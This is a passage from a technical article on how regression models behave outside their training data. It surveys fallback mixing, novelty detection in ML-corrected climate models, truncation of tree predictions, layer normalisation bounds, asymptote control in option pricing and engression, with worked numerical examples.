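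| Artificial functions that shrink away from the centre | 11.29 | 1.72 | 0.71 |
| Weather at other stations and times | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| Age from corrupted face photographs | 8.36 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Review scores, trained on Amazon and tested on Yelp | 1.72 | 1.50 | 1.47 |

The artificial tests used random functions of ten inputs, drawn from a Gaussian process. Training inputs ranged from −1 to 1 and test inputs from −2 to 2, so only about one test point in a thousand was within the training range on all ten inputs. The researchers also ran TrustMix with an "oracle" fallback, the distribution that generated the functions, which no forecaster would know in practice. The oracle improved the score only from 1.44 to 1.41 in the first test and from 0.71 to 0.66 in the second.

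Those small gaps are weak evidence of how well a constant predicts in general. The best possible prediction, which uses the true Gaussian process and all the training data, scored 1.39 in the first test, barely better than the oracle version's 1.41. The training data therefore held almost no information about most of the test points. Since the true process also has an average of zero everywhere, the test's design made a constant close to the best available prediction, which it wouldn't be for functions with a trend.

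On the face photographs, widening the spread accounted for about 92% of the improvement over the original network. The fallback still made the predictions more useful. TrustMix's nominal 95% intervals contained 83% of the true ages, while the widening method's contained 85% but were about seven times as wide. On the reviews, the fallback added almost nothing.

The weather results look weaker when judged by coverage. On unfamiliar data, TrustMix's 95% intervals contained only 85% of the outcomes, compared with 89% for the original network. The method that nearly matched TrustMix's score on this data without using a fallback reached 93%, with wider intervals. Ziomek and colleagues treat coverage as secondary because they fitted every method to the likelihood, but a user who needs intervals to contain the outcome 95% of the time would probably choose a different method. TrustMix's low coverage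 may be partly due to its narrow default fallback.

### How well distance ranks the errors

Any such switch depends on the base model doing worse at larger distances. Ziomek and colleagues measured this with the rank correlation between the deviation score and the base model's loss. The correlation was positive in every run but ranged from 0.08 for predicting a ship's engine power to 0.49 for the faces. For the weather, it was 0.22.

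Suppose the worst tenth of predictions count as failures and a hard switch flags the most distant tenth of inputs. If distance and loss are related as in a two-dimensional normal distribution, about 33% of the flagged inputs are failures at a correlation of 0.49, 18% at 0.22 and 13% at 0.08, compared with 10% if inputs were flagged at random. The losses in the break-even example require 22%. With those losses, the switch would reduce the expected loss for the faces but not for the weather or the ship, so even a statistically significant correlation can be too weak to justify switching.

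On ImageNet, the fallback never had a better score than the base model, even on the most distant images, and yet the mixture scored better than both. Mixing probabilities shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.02 on another, while the fallback gives it 0.1 on both. The average negative log-likelihood is 2.01 for the classifier and 2.30 for the fallback, but 1.75 for an equal mixture. The mixture gives up a little on the first image and avoids a very heavy penalty on the second. (TrustMix actually mixes the class scores before converting them to probabilities, but the same hedging is at work.)

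The base model in that comparison is the version inside TrustMix, after fitting has rescaled its class scores. TrustMix has no such advantage over the untouched network. On corrupted images, a vision transformer scored 3.25 on its own and 3.28 with TrustMix, a tie. An older network, ResNet-152, scored 3.49 on its own and 3.67 with TrustMix, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 4.0 to 6.9 percentage points. TrustMix did reduce that gap on smaller image collections, for example from 28.8 to 19.2 points for one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

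### A switch in the other direction

The base model is usually the more complicated one, but it can be the simpler one. A regression tree's constant predictions work well among the training data but can't follow a trend beyond them. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) therefore keeps the constant for familiar inputs and switches to a Gaussian process for the others. The trees are "oblique" because each split tests a weighted sum of the inputs, and "Bayesian" because the weights have probability distributions and the prediction averages over many draws from them.

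Each leaf, or final group of training cases, has its own deviation score, the Mahalanobis distance $d$ from the centre of its inputs. The weight on the Gaussian process is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\tau)/T}},$$

which is one half at the cutoff $\tau$ and changes faster there if the constant $T$ is small. By default, $\tau$ is the 99th percentile of the training distances, the same percentile that Hsieh used. Unlike TrustMix, the method doesn't learn from errors how the weight should change with distance.

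On 20 standard datasets, the combined model had a lower error than the plain tree on 14, a higher error on five and the same error on one. In the best case, the error fell from 9.87% to 7.67% of the largest outcome, and in the worst it rose from 4.98% to 5.82%. The comparison is biased toward the Gaussian process, because the researchers tried two kernels in each round and kept whichever had the lower error on the test data. The datasets were split at random, so few test inputs were unlike the training data.

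A separate experiment did test extrapolation, using the function $2x_1+3x_2+x_3$ with training inputs between 0 and 1 and test inputs up to 2. The combined model did far better than the tree. This was predictable, because a tree can't predict values above those it was trained on. The function never exceeds 6 in the training range, but it averages 9.9 over the most distant test inputs, where every variable is between 1.3 and 2. Andonovikj and colleagues didn't include linear regression, which has the same form as this function.

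### Climate models with a learned correction

Climate modellers have a better fallback than a line or a constant, because they can return to physical equations that don't depend on the training data. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, started from a climate model with a grid of about 200 km. They trained neural networks to correct it towards a much more expensive model with a 3 km grid. The state $x_i$ of each column of air then changes according to

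$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=f_i(X)+\eta(x_i)\,g(x_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the physical model, which depends on the whole atmosphere $X$, and $g$ is the learned correction. The novelty detector $\eta$ is 1 for familiar columns and 0 for unfamiliar ones. Setting it to 0 turns off the correction and leaves the physical model in charge.

Here a bad prediction does more damage than in an ordinary forecast, because it becomes part of the next input. A simulated year has about 35,000 steps of 15 minutes. If a correction makes a column too warm, the column moves further from the training data, which can make the next correction worse.

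The simplest detector checked whether the temperature at each of 79 heights was within its training range. A better one, a one-class support vector machine, added up an atmospheric column's similarities to a selection of training columns and flagged the column if the total was below a cutoff. This method can catch unusual combinations of individually ordinary values. In the 2022 simulations, a correction that included winds crashed the model after 38 days. With the similarity detector applied to temperature and humidity, the simulation completed the year, and its error in lower-air temperature was 1.53 °C, compared with 2.09 °C for the physical model alone. The range check also prevented the crash, but the temperature error was 5.15 °C.

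The team later found that its software had applied the wind corrections upside down, with the lowest level's correction at the top of the column. This error had caused some of the instability that the detector prevented. After the team fixed it and damped the corrections in the upper atmosphere, the simulations no longer crashed without a detector, but the similarity detector still made them more accurate in the upper air. Averaged over four networks, it cut the temperature error there from 3.30 to 1.24 °C, compared with 2.48 °C for the physical model, while turning off the correction in about 21% of columns. It left the lower-air error almost unchanged. Most of the benefit came from the networks that did worst without it.

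Sanford and colleagues also compared their on/off detector with six gradual versions. The gradual versions had temperature errors of 1.45 to 1.61 °C, compared with 1.58 °C for the on/off detector, and the errors in rain and moisture differed just as little. Those runs contain the wind error and cover one simulated year each, so they are only weak evidence that how gradually the detector switches matters less than where it switches.

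A detector can limit the harm a correction does, but it can't make a poor correction useful. Donahue, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Applying corrective machine learning in the E3SM atmosphere model in C++ (EAMxx)* that the same kind of correction was less effective in another climate model.

### Letting the model estimate its own error

A distance can't flag a familiar input that the model predicts badly, whereas an estimate of the error might. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network to compute the effects of rising moist air, which produces thunderstorms, and gave it extra outputs that predict the size of its own error. The fallback is the conventional physical scheme for the same process. The switch converts the predicted error into a percentile $q$ of the errors predicted on validation data. The network gets full weight below the 10th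 percentile and none above the 60th, and in between its weight is

$$\lambda=\frac{60-q}{60-10}.$$

The researchers ran the mixture for one simulated year and compared average rainfall at each latitude with observations. The error was 0.387 mm per day for the mixture, 0.491 for the conventional scheme and 0.600 for a network on its own. But they had tried many settings and chosen this one because it gave the lowest value of this same error. They had also trained the standalone network differently, without the penalty for violating conservation laws. A mixture can therefore match the observations better than its parts, but it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in another year.

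The predicted error was highest in moist, unstable air, mainly in the tropics. Heuer and colleagues attribute this to both scarce training data and the natural variability of storms, but only the scarcity involves extrapolation. When the network moved to a new climate model, the estimates gave it an unexpectedly high average weight of 67%, compared with the 35% it would have had on inputs like the validation data. The new inputs may have been easier, or the error estimate, which comes from the same network, may have been too low on inputs the network had never seen. The researchers write that a separate novelty detector might be more reliable on such inputs.

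### When to make no prediction

If neither the base model nor the fallback can be trusted, a forecaster can abstain. Abstaining also incurs a loss, such as a delay or an expert's time, and is the best choice when that loss is lower than the expected loss of the best available prediction. Suppose the base model has failed, with a loss of 10, and the fallback has a loss of 3 if its assumption holds and 10 if not. If abstaining means calling in a hydrologist, at a loss of 4, it is better than the fallback once the chance that the assumption is wrong exceeds one in seven. If the loss from calling in the hydrologist is only 2, abstaining is always better than the fallback.

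Far from the data, it may be impossible to estimate that chance. A forecaster can then find the range of outcomes that defensible assumptions allow and check whether the decision is the same across that range. In an earlier example, a slope between 0 and 6 limited the outcome at $x=6$ to between 9 and 27. If the dam operator opens the gates only above 30, they stay closed for every value in that range, so the forecaster has no reason to abstain. If the threshold is 20, the midpoint of 18 suggests leaving the gates closed, but the assumptions don't support that choice over opening them. Reporting 18 would then be worse than reporting nothing if it led the operator to stop looking for better information.

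Ordinary models don't abstain from predicting unless someone builds in that option. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) describes this problem in flow models, which turn random noise into a prediction step by step and produce plausible results even for impossible inputs. The paper also cites FourCastNet, a neural weather model. A version trained without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 predicted mild conditions when tested on Category 5 storms, where it should have deferred to a physical model. A wrong but plausible forecast is more dangerous than an absurd one because readers have no reason to doubt it.

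Some systems can't abstain at all. A climate simulation needs a value for every column at every step, so the closest it can come to abstaining is turning off the correction. A moving car also keeps doing something while its software hasn't produced a stable result. Tsakonas and colleagues recount the fatal 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car's software kept changing its classification of a person walking a bicycle, and the car drove on instead of making an emergency stop. The designer of such a system has to choose in advance what it will do when its model abstains.

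## Keeping predictions within bounds

A deviation score can miss an input that the model handles badly, and the fallback can also be wrong. Some methods use neither. They limit how extreme any prediction can be, and they don't require knowing which trend the outcome follows. The simplest methods clip the finished prediction to the limit, and others build the limit into the network.

### Linear models inside trees

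A linear model tree fits a regression instead of a constant in each leaf, so it can follow a trend, but each regression is fitted only to the training cases in its own leaf. A new input can be outside its leaf's data but well inside the training data as a whole. Because of this local fitting, one college determined the slope of a salary line in the study by Loh and colleagues.

They tested four ways of limiting extrapolation errors. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the leaf's prediction, $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ the smallest and largest training outcomes in the leaf, and $r = y_{\max} - y_{\min}$.

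1. Truncate to the leaf's range: $\min\{\max\{\hat f(x),\,y_{\min}\},\,y_{\max}\}$.
2. Do the same with a margin, so that the limits are $y_{\min}-cr$ and $y_{\max}+cr$. The tests used $c=0.1$.
3. Truncate to the range of outcomes in the whole training set.
4. Winsorize, which means moving the input instead of the output. Each variable $x_j$ outside the leaf's range $[a_j,b_j]$ moves to the nearer end of that range, and the model predicts for the new point.

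Suppose a leaf has inputs from 0 to 10, outcomes from 18 to 52, and the fitted line $20+3x$. Suppose also that outcomes in the whole training set run from 5 to 90.

| Rule | Prediction at $x=11$ | Prediction at $x=40$ |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 53 | 140 |
| Leaf's range | 52 | 52 |
| Leaf's range with a 10% margin | 53 | 55.4 |
| Whole training range | 53 | 90 |
| Winsorization | 50 | 50 |

Truncation leaves any prediction within the limits unchanged, even a wrong one. In one leaf of the salary tree, two large public universities bend a quadratic curve downward, but the curve's predictions at the far right are all ordinary salaries, so truncation doesn't change them. Winsorization does, because it acts on the inputs. But it limits each variable separately, so it would not adjust the day with a warm dawn and a cold noon.

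Truncating a prediction to fixed limits can't make it worse if the true outcome is certain to lie within them, because truncation moves any prediction outside the limits closer to every value inside them. For example, setting negative pollution forecasts to zero can't increase their error, since pollution is never negative. But new outcomes can fall outside the range of the training outcomes, as a record flood does, so truncating to that range can make a prediction worse.

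Truncation also limits the size of an error without correcting its direction. This matters for ensembles like Hsieh's, whose members disagreed about the sign of the prediction during the Beijing storm. Suppose 60 members predict −1,000, 40 predict 1,000, and predictions must lie between 0 and 500. Truncating the average gives 0, while averaging the truncated predictions gives 200. The data support neither result, although both are within bounds.

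### Tests on 52 datasets

Loh and colleagues combined the four rules with seven kinds of leaf model, from a straight line in one variable to a cubic or a regression on all the variables. They divided each version's mean squared error by the error of the same model without limits, and averaged these ratios over datasets. They trained on a random half of each of 46 datasets and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The other six datasets came with their own test sets.

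The limits seldom raised the average error, and never by more than one or two percent. They helped most where the leaf model was most flexible, especially for cubics, followed by quadratics and regressions on all the variables. The gains were larger on the six datasets with their own test sets. Loh and colleagues attribute this to those test sets being larger, which gives more chances for a bad extrapolation.

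Truncating predictions to the range of the whole training set worked best for leaf models with several variables, while truncating to the leaf's own range plus a 10% margin was slightly better for curves in one variable. These results are averages over datasets, so the loss on a single dataset could be larger.

A comparison of fifteen methods suggests that it is better to limit a trend than to give it up. Trees with constant leaves had the highest average errors, although they can't produce an absurd value. Truncated trees with linear leaves were among the best, and they were also much smaller. The truncated tree whose leaves used all the variables had 2.8 leaves on average, compared with 35.5 for one kind of tree with constant leaves.

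### What the large-sample theorem covers

If the true relation is a straight line, limiting a well-estimated model's predictions can only make them worse. But Loh and colleagues prove that, for each of the four rules, the difference in mean squared error between the limited and unlimited linear models tends to zero as the sample grows.

The proof works because the limits widen as the training set grows. Suppose $y=x$ without noise and the inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 training points, the largest input is on average about 0.99, so a new input from the same distribution can exceed it only slightly, and Winsorization adds almost no error. The gap between the largest training input and 1 shrinks toward zero as more data is added.

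The theorem assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution, and an input at $x=2$ does not. Winsorization predicts about 1 there when the true value is 2, and a million more training points between 0 and 1 would not reduce the error. The theorem shows that limits are nearly harmless for the occasional outlier in a large random sample, but it does not apply to a storm with four times the rainfall of any in the training data. The results on the 46 randomly split datasets have much the same limitation.

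### What layer normalisation does

A network can also have a limit built into its structure. Layer normalisation, a standard component of many networks, takes the values $z_1,\dots,z_m$ in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde z_j=\frac{z_j-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m z_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(z_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Layer normalisation removes the overall size of a layer's values and keeps only their pattern. For example, it turns both 1, 2 and 3 and 100, 200 and 300 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Engineers introduced it to make training easier, but *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) shows that it also changes how a network extrapolates.

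The effect is easiest to see with one input. Suppose each unit in a very wide first layer computes $wx+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. The standard deviation across the layer is then $\sqrt{x^2+1}$, so after normalisation each unit has the value

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}\,w+\frac{1}{\sqrt{x^2+1}}\,b.$$

The factor on $w$ is 0.71 at $x=1$, 0.95 at $x=3$ and 0.995 at $x=10$, and it never exceeds 1. The rest of the network receives almost the same value for every $x$ beyond 10, so the prediction levels off.

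Winsorization makes the prediction level off exactly where the data end. Here, how soon it levels off depends on the distance from the origin, so if the data stop at $x=1$, the prediction can still change considerably before levelling off. The origin also matters within the data. Without centring, air pressures of 990 and 1,030 hectopascals both give a factor of almost exactly 1, which makes them nearly indistinguishable to the network.

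### From one layer to a bound

Without normalisation, a wide ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines, with nothing to bound its predictions. Ziomek and colleagues prove that for some training sets, the expected output of an infinitely wide network, averaged over the random starting weights, grows without limit. Their proof uses inputs that all lie at acute angles to one another, as measurements of rain and wind do if every value is positive and the means haven't been subtracted. The kernel $K(x,x_i)$ then grows with $x$ for every training point $x_i$, and the growing terms don't all cancel.

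Normalisation limits the output of a network with fixed weights. The normalised values have a fixed total size, so the later layers only receive inputs from a bounded region, provided no connection bypasses the normalised layer. But the limit depends on the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that weight settings that fit the training data equally well can lack a common limit, so a normalised layer and a low training error aren't enough to determine how large a network's outputs can get.

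Their main theorem gets round this by taking account of gradient descent. With at least one normalised layer anywhere in the network, $K(x,x)$ never exceeds some constant $C$, however large $x$ is. Since $K$ is a dot product of gradients, $|K(x,x_i)|$ can't exceed $C$ either. The trained network's expected output is a sum of such terms with weights that training has fixed, so it is bounded everywhere. The same facts give an explicit limit,

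$$|f(x)|\le Y\sqrt{\frac{nC}{\lambda}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training points, $Y$ the largest outcome in absolute value, and $\lambda$ the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training points. This eigenvalue is close to zero when two training inputs are nearly identical. (The formula printed in the paper has $Y$ under the square root. That can't be right in general, because doubling every outcome doubles the predictions but would raise such a limit by only 41%. The conclusion that the output is bounded still holds.)

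The limit can be very loose. If two training points both have the outcome 10, with $C=1$ and a kernel value of 0.999 between them, then $\lambda=0.001$ and the formula allows predictions up to 447. A sharper calculation for these outcomes gives a limit of about 10. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is for the worst case. They give the example of a robot arm whose network receives camera images brighter than any in training and responds with an extreme voltage. If the arm's motor burns out at 20 volts, a guaranteed limit of 447 volts would be little help, but truncating the output at 20 would protect the motor whatever the network predicted.

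The theorem also requires infinite width. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) compared kernel predictions with trained networks and found that adding a layer to both the network and the kernel did not affect their errors in the same way. The simple argument about fixed weights still shows that a real network with a normalised layer is bounded, but the theorem doesn't reliably give the bound.

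### Proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues first trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, with and without normalisation, on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. In all three cases, the plain network continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of the normalised networks soon levelled off, whichever layer was normalised. Only the plain network therefore extrapolated the straight line correctly.

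The first practical test used 45,730 records of protein structures, each with nine physical and chemical measurements. The outcome was how far a protein's atoms deviate from their positions in a reference structure. The researchers trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on all the larger ones and on held-out smaller ones. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

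| Model | $R^2$, smaller proteins | $R^2$, larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with layer normalisation | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Plain network | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The models were nearly equal on proteins of the sizes seen in training, so a test on random rows would have given no reason to prefer normalisation. On larger proteins, normalisation cut the squared error by about 28% relative to the plain network. The plain network made more extreme predictions on these proteins, and its errors grew faster with surface area.

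XGBoost's result complicates the explanation, because the predictions of boosted trees are bounded too, and yet they did worst. Bounding the predictions evidently wasn't enough on its own, so where they level off and how they respond to the other eight measurements must matter too. The comparison didn't include a linear regression or a truncated version of the plain network, which would have helped to separate these effects.

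In the second test, the networks learned to estimate people's ages from photographs of faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian. The unfamiliar test set contained faces labelled "Others". On those faces, $R^2$ was 0.47 with normalisation before the first hidden layer and 0.42 with it before every hidden layer, a difference within the margin of error. The network with normalisation before only the second layer did less well, and the network without normalisation did clearly worst. All four did about equally well on familiar groups.

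This supports normalisation as a practical choice, but is weaker evidence for the theory. The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit, and a face from another population is no larger than the faces in the training set. Some of the benefit may come from how normalisation changes training.

Ziomek and colleagues write that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, and that for some datasets a user will want to continue a linear trend. They don't present normalisation as a solution to extrapolation. Two of them later developed TrustMix, which lets the user choose the fallback.

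### Setting the asymptotes by hand

Theory sometimes shows how the outcome behaves at extreme inputs, even though it is hard to compute for inputs in between. This is common in pricing derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another price. A call option, for example, is the right to buy a share at a fixed strike price on a later date. If the share price is far above the strike, the holder will almost certainly buy, so with zero interest the option is worth about the share price minus the strike. If the share price is far below the strike, the option is worth almost nothing. Plotted against the share price, these two values form straight lines, the asymptotes that the pricing function approaches at the extremes.

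Banks train neural networks to imitate slow pricing calculations. Stress tests require prices under conditions far from the current market, where the network has no training data. Antonov explains in *How can our knowledge of asymptotics translate into control* why training on a wider range isn't a satisfactory answer. Nobody knows in advance how wide the range must be, a wide range needs many more training points, and the network may fit ordinary conditions less well because it has to fit the extremes too.

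In *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control*, Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg (2020) first build a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that has the known asymptotes of the true function. They then train a network on the difference between the function and the spline. A special layer forces the network's output to zero outside a chosen region, so the prediction there is just the spline's value. They demonstrated the method on SABR, a standard model of how option prices vary with the strike. According to *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, one of their employers planned to use the method but had not yet put it into production.

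The special layer is a sum of bell-shaped curves, which is slow to compute. Routray and Hientzsch (2024), in *Enforcing Asymptotic Behavior with DNNs for Approximation and Regression in Finance*, replace it with a polynomial. For one input and a region from $l$ to $u$, their prediction is

$$f(x)=A(x)+N(x)\,Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(x-l)^2(x-u)^2}{lu}&l\le x\le u\\[4pt]0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

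where $A$ is the curve with the known asymptotes and $N$ is an ordinary network. At $l$ and $u$, both $Z$ and its slope are zero, so the network's contribution fades out smoothly and the prediction has no jump or kink. However wild $N$ becomes outside the region, the prediction ignores it.

They tested this on a call option with a strike of 10, a volatility of 10% a year and one year to expiry, using $l=7$ and $u=13$. These limits are reasonable, since the Black–Scholes value at a share price of 13 is within 0.002 of the asymptote. The combined model fitted better than a plain network and converged faster. But the training prices ran from 0 to 20, and the researchers estimated the asymptotes from the data below 7 and above 13. The test therefore shows that the construction helps a network fit tails that are covered by the training data. How well the method predicts beyond that data depends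 on whether the theory behind the asymptotes is right, and the test doesn't measure this.

The point where the asymptote takes over also matters. Amiriyan and Boutaib (2026), in *Asymptotically-informed neural networks for Black-Scholes implied volatility computation*, warn that many asymptotic formulas become accurate only at strikes and maturities far beyond those in real markets. That leaves a gap between the edge of the data and the region where the formula is accurate. They study the reverse problem, recovering volatility from an option's price, which is very sensitive to small errors when the price is extreme. Their networks combine a separate approximation for each extreme with one for the middle, and learn from training data where to pass from one to another. These networks were often several orders of magnitude more accurate than standard ones.

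### A rising and a saturating target

The same pricing formula contains one function that keeps rising and one that levels off. As the share price rises, the value of a call option rises with it indefinitely. As volatility rises, the value approaches the share price and stops, because nobody would pay more for the right to buy a share than for the share itself. For a share price and strike of 10 and zero interest, the value is

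$$10\,\big(2\Phi(B/2)-1\big),$$

where $B$ is the annual volatility times the square root of the number of years. A volatility of 50% over four years gives $B=1$.

Suppose a model has learned the first function perfectly up to a share price of 11 (with the 10% volatility and one year used above) and the second perfectly up to $B=1$. For these functions, Winsorization and truncation to the training range both keep the prediction constant beyond those limits.

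| | Share price 20 | $B=2$ | $B=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10.00 | 6.83 | 9.88 |
| Constant continuation | 1.10 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Linear continuation | 8.67 | 7.35 | 17.91 |
| Known asymptote | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Linear continuation, truncated to the known limits | 10.00 | 7.35 | 10.00 |

On the rising function, the constant is off by 8.90, and its error grows by about 1 with each further unit of the share price. On the saturating function, the constant's error never exceeds 6.17, while the line's error has no limit. The line is still the better choice until about $B=4.3$, because the curve keeps rising well past the data before it flattens. Knowing that an outcome will eventually level off is therefore not enough reason to hold it constant from the edge of the data.

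The asymptote is almost exact at the share price of 20 and at $B=5$, but it is much too high at $B=2$, which lies in the gap that Amiriyan and Boutaib describe.

The method in the last row of the table follows the trend but also applies two limits on option values. With zero interest and no dividends, a call is worth at least the share price minus the strike, and at most the share price. At a share price of 20, the lower limit raises the line's prediction from 8.67 to 10, and at $B=5$ the upper limit reduces it from 17.91 to 10. Since the true value always lies within these limits, truncating to them can't increase the error, unlike truncating to the range of past outcomes. Few outcomes outside finance have limits this tight on both sides. Streamflow and air pollution can't fall below zero, for example, but no comparable rule sets an upper limit on them.

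## Building assumptions about the unseen region into the model

Limits on a prediction rule out absurd values but don't determine where in the allowed range the outcome will fall. To narrow the range, a modeller has to assume something about how the function continues beyond the training data, and can build that assumption into a nonlinear model that still learns everything else from the data.

### Noise inside the function

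Regression models usually add the noise last, as in $Y=g(X)+\eta$. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, assume instead that the noise changes the input before the function acts on it:

$$Y=g(X+\eta).$$

For example, a gauge may record 50 mm of rain when an average of 55 mm fell across the catchment. The river responds to the 55 mm, so the flow recorded with the 50 mm reading contains information about the response to 55 mm.

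Suppose the outcome is $g(x+\text{noise})$ with $g(u)=u^2$, the training inputs run from 1 to 3, and the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At $x=3$, the outcomes range from $2^2=4$ to $4^2=16$, so they include $g(4)$, the value of the curve one unit beyond the training inputs. To use these outcomes, the model has to match each one to a noise value, which it can do using data from inside the range. At $x=2$, three quarters of the outcomes are below 6.25, which is the median outcome at $x=2.5$. The noise must therefore be below 0.5 three quarters of the time. At $x=3$, three quarters of the outcomes are below 12.25, so $g(3.5)=12.25$. The other percentiles give the rest of the curve up to $x=4$.

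Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, their method recovers $g$ up to $x_{\max}+\eta_{\max}$, the largest training input plus the largest noise value, so it can extrapolate farther when there is more noise. The proof requires the model to be correct, the noise to be symmetric, and $g$ to be curved and to keep rising or keep falling near the edge.

This works only if the model fits the whole distribution of outcomes. Least squares uses only the average outcome at each input, here $x^2+\tfrac13$, and any curve through those averages up to $x=3$ fits perfectly, whatever its shape beyond that point. Estimating each percentile separately has the same problem, because every percentile curve also stops at $x=3$. The extra information comes from requiring one function and one noise distribution to produce all the percentiles. If the noise is instead added after applying $g$, even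 the full distribution doesn't help, because the outcomes at $x=3$ range from 8 to 10 and give no information about $g(4)$.

Engression is a network that takes an input and a random number and returns a simulated outcome. Training minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\,|Y-\hat Y|-\tfrac12\,|\hat Y-\hat Y'|\,\Big],$$

where $\hat Y$ and $\hat Y'$ are two independent simulated outcomes for the same input. The first term penalises distance from the real outcome. On its own it would make the network always return the median, so the second term rewards spread. The total is smallest when the simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones.

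Medians are easier to extrapolate than averages. In the example, the median at $x=3.5$ is $g(3.5)$, which the data determine. The average there depends on $g$ from 2.5 to 4.5, and the data don't determine $g$ in the last quarter of that range.

### When the noise comes last

In an engression model, noise of a given size moves the outcome more where $g$ is steep. If the noise is actually added after the function is applied, the outcomes have the same spread at every input, and the model can reproduce this only with a constant slope. The fit then tends towards a straight line.

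Shen and Meinshausen prove this for a quadratic function observed at only two inputs. As the sample grows, the fitted curvature tends to zero and the fit approaches the line through the two true values. For $x+x^2$ observed at 2 and 3, the line is $6x-6$, which gives 30 at $x=6$, where the true value is 42. A least-squares quadratic does worse because infinitely many quadratics fit two points equally well, and their errors at other inputs can be arbitrarily large.

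The proof covers the easy case of two points, which a line can always pass through. When inputs lie all along a curve, no engression model can match both the bend and the constant spread, and the proof doesn't cover how the model fits such data. The opposite error is also possible: if outcomes spread out at high values because the instrument is less precise there, the model may fit a steepening function.

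The method still did well on real data. Shen and Meinshausen took 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health, and predicted each variable from the other where possible. They trained on the lower or upper part of the predictor's range and tested on the rest, which gave 590 tests. They chose the networks' settings by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above that of the best method in the same test.

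| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 12% | 3% |
| Network trained on absolute error | 22% | 9% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Network trained on squared error | 41% | 25% |
| Quantile forest | 62% | 28% |

Linear regression beat the usual kind of network, as it did on Hsieh's outliers, but not the network trained on absolute error. The latter's performance depended heavily on its settings. Averaged over all 18 settings, its figure in the first column rises from 22% to 64%, while engression's rises only from 12% to 14%. Engression's lower sensitivity to settings is an advantage outside the data, where a forecaster has no outcomes to tune on.

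Predicting in both directions also made the test harder, because the noise assumption can't fully hold in both. However, the 590 tests reuse the same 30 pairs, so they are much weaker evidence than 590 separate problems would be.

### From one variable to interactions

Šola and colleagues extended engression to the drug screens mentioned at the start, where the training data include each drug only on its own. Their method, DExtrI, adds together one curve for each variable and one or more interaction terms. With two drugs, an interaction term has the form $g(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\eta)$.

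Suppose doses $x_1$ and $x_2$ of two drugs produce the outcome $e^{x_1+x_2+\eta}$, where $\eta$ is noise with median zero. With only one drug present, the median outcome is $e^{x_1}$ or $e^{x_2}$. The additive formula $e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}-1$ matches all those medians, but for one unit of each drug it predicts 4.44, while the true median is 7.39. We can still distinguish the two models from single-drug data by comparing the spread of outcomes at different doses. Under the true model, outcomes vary 2.72 times as much at one unit of a single drug as with no drug, whereas an additive model with noise added last has the same spread at both.

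On a screen of 38 cancer drugs, DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05 on drug combinations, compared with 1.48 for engression and 1.68 for an additive network. These errors are in units of the training outcomes' variance, so even DExtrI's typical error was about one standard deviation of those outcomes. On a larger screen of 101 drugs, the additive network had a lower error than DExtrI (0.73 against 0.82), possibly because effects in that screen are closer to additive, as they were for the gene pairs.

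Šola and colleagues also predicted how well small networks would perform when five of their training settings changed together. The training data were 39 runs in which only one setting changed at a time. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, but practically tied with engression on one of those seven.

The theory behind DExtrI needs stronger assumptions than the one-variable version. If the noise enters several interactions in the same proportion, two models with different interactions can produce identical single-drug data. The software also doesn't enforce all the conditions of the proof, so the test results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

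### Inputs that fold or straighten the unseen region

A modeller can also change the inputs instead of the noise. In the sine experiment described earlier, a network trained between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ had an error of 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. When Aguilar and colleagues trained the same network on $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead of $x$, the error fell to 0.3%. The new inputs repeat every $2\pi$, so every point outside the training range has the same inputs as a point inside it, and the network no longer has to extrapolate.

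The assumption is that the function repeats with a known period. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the Taylor polynomial, which looks almost identical to that function inside the window, the error was 99.8%.

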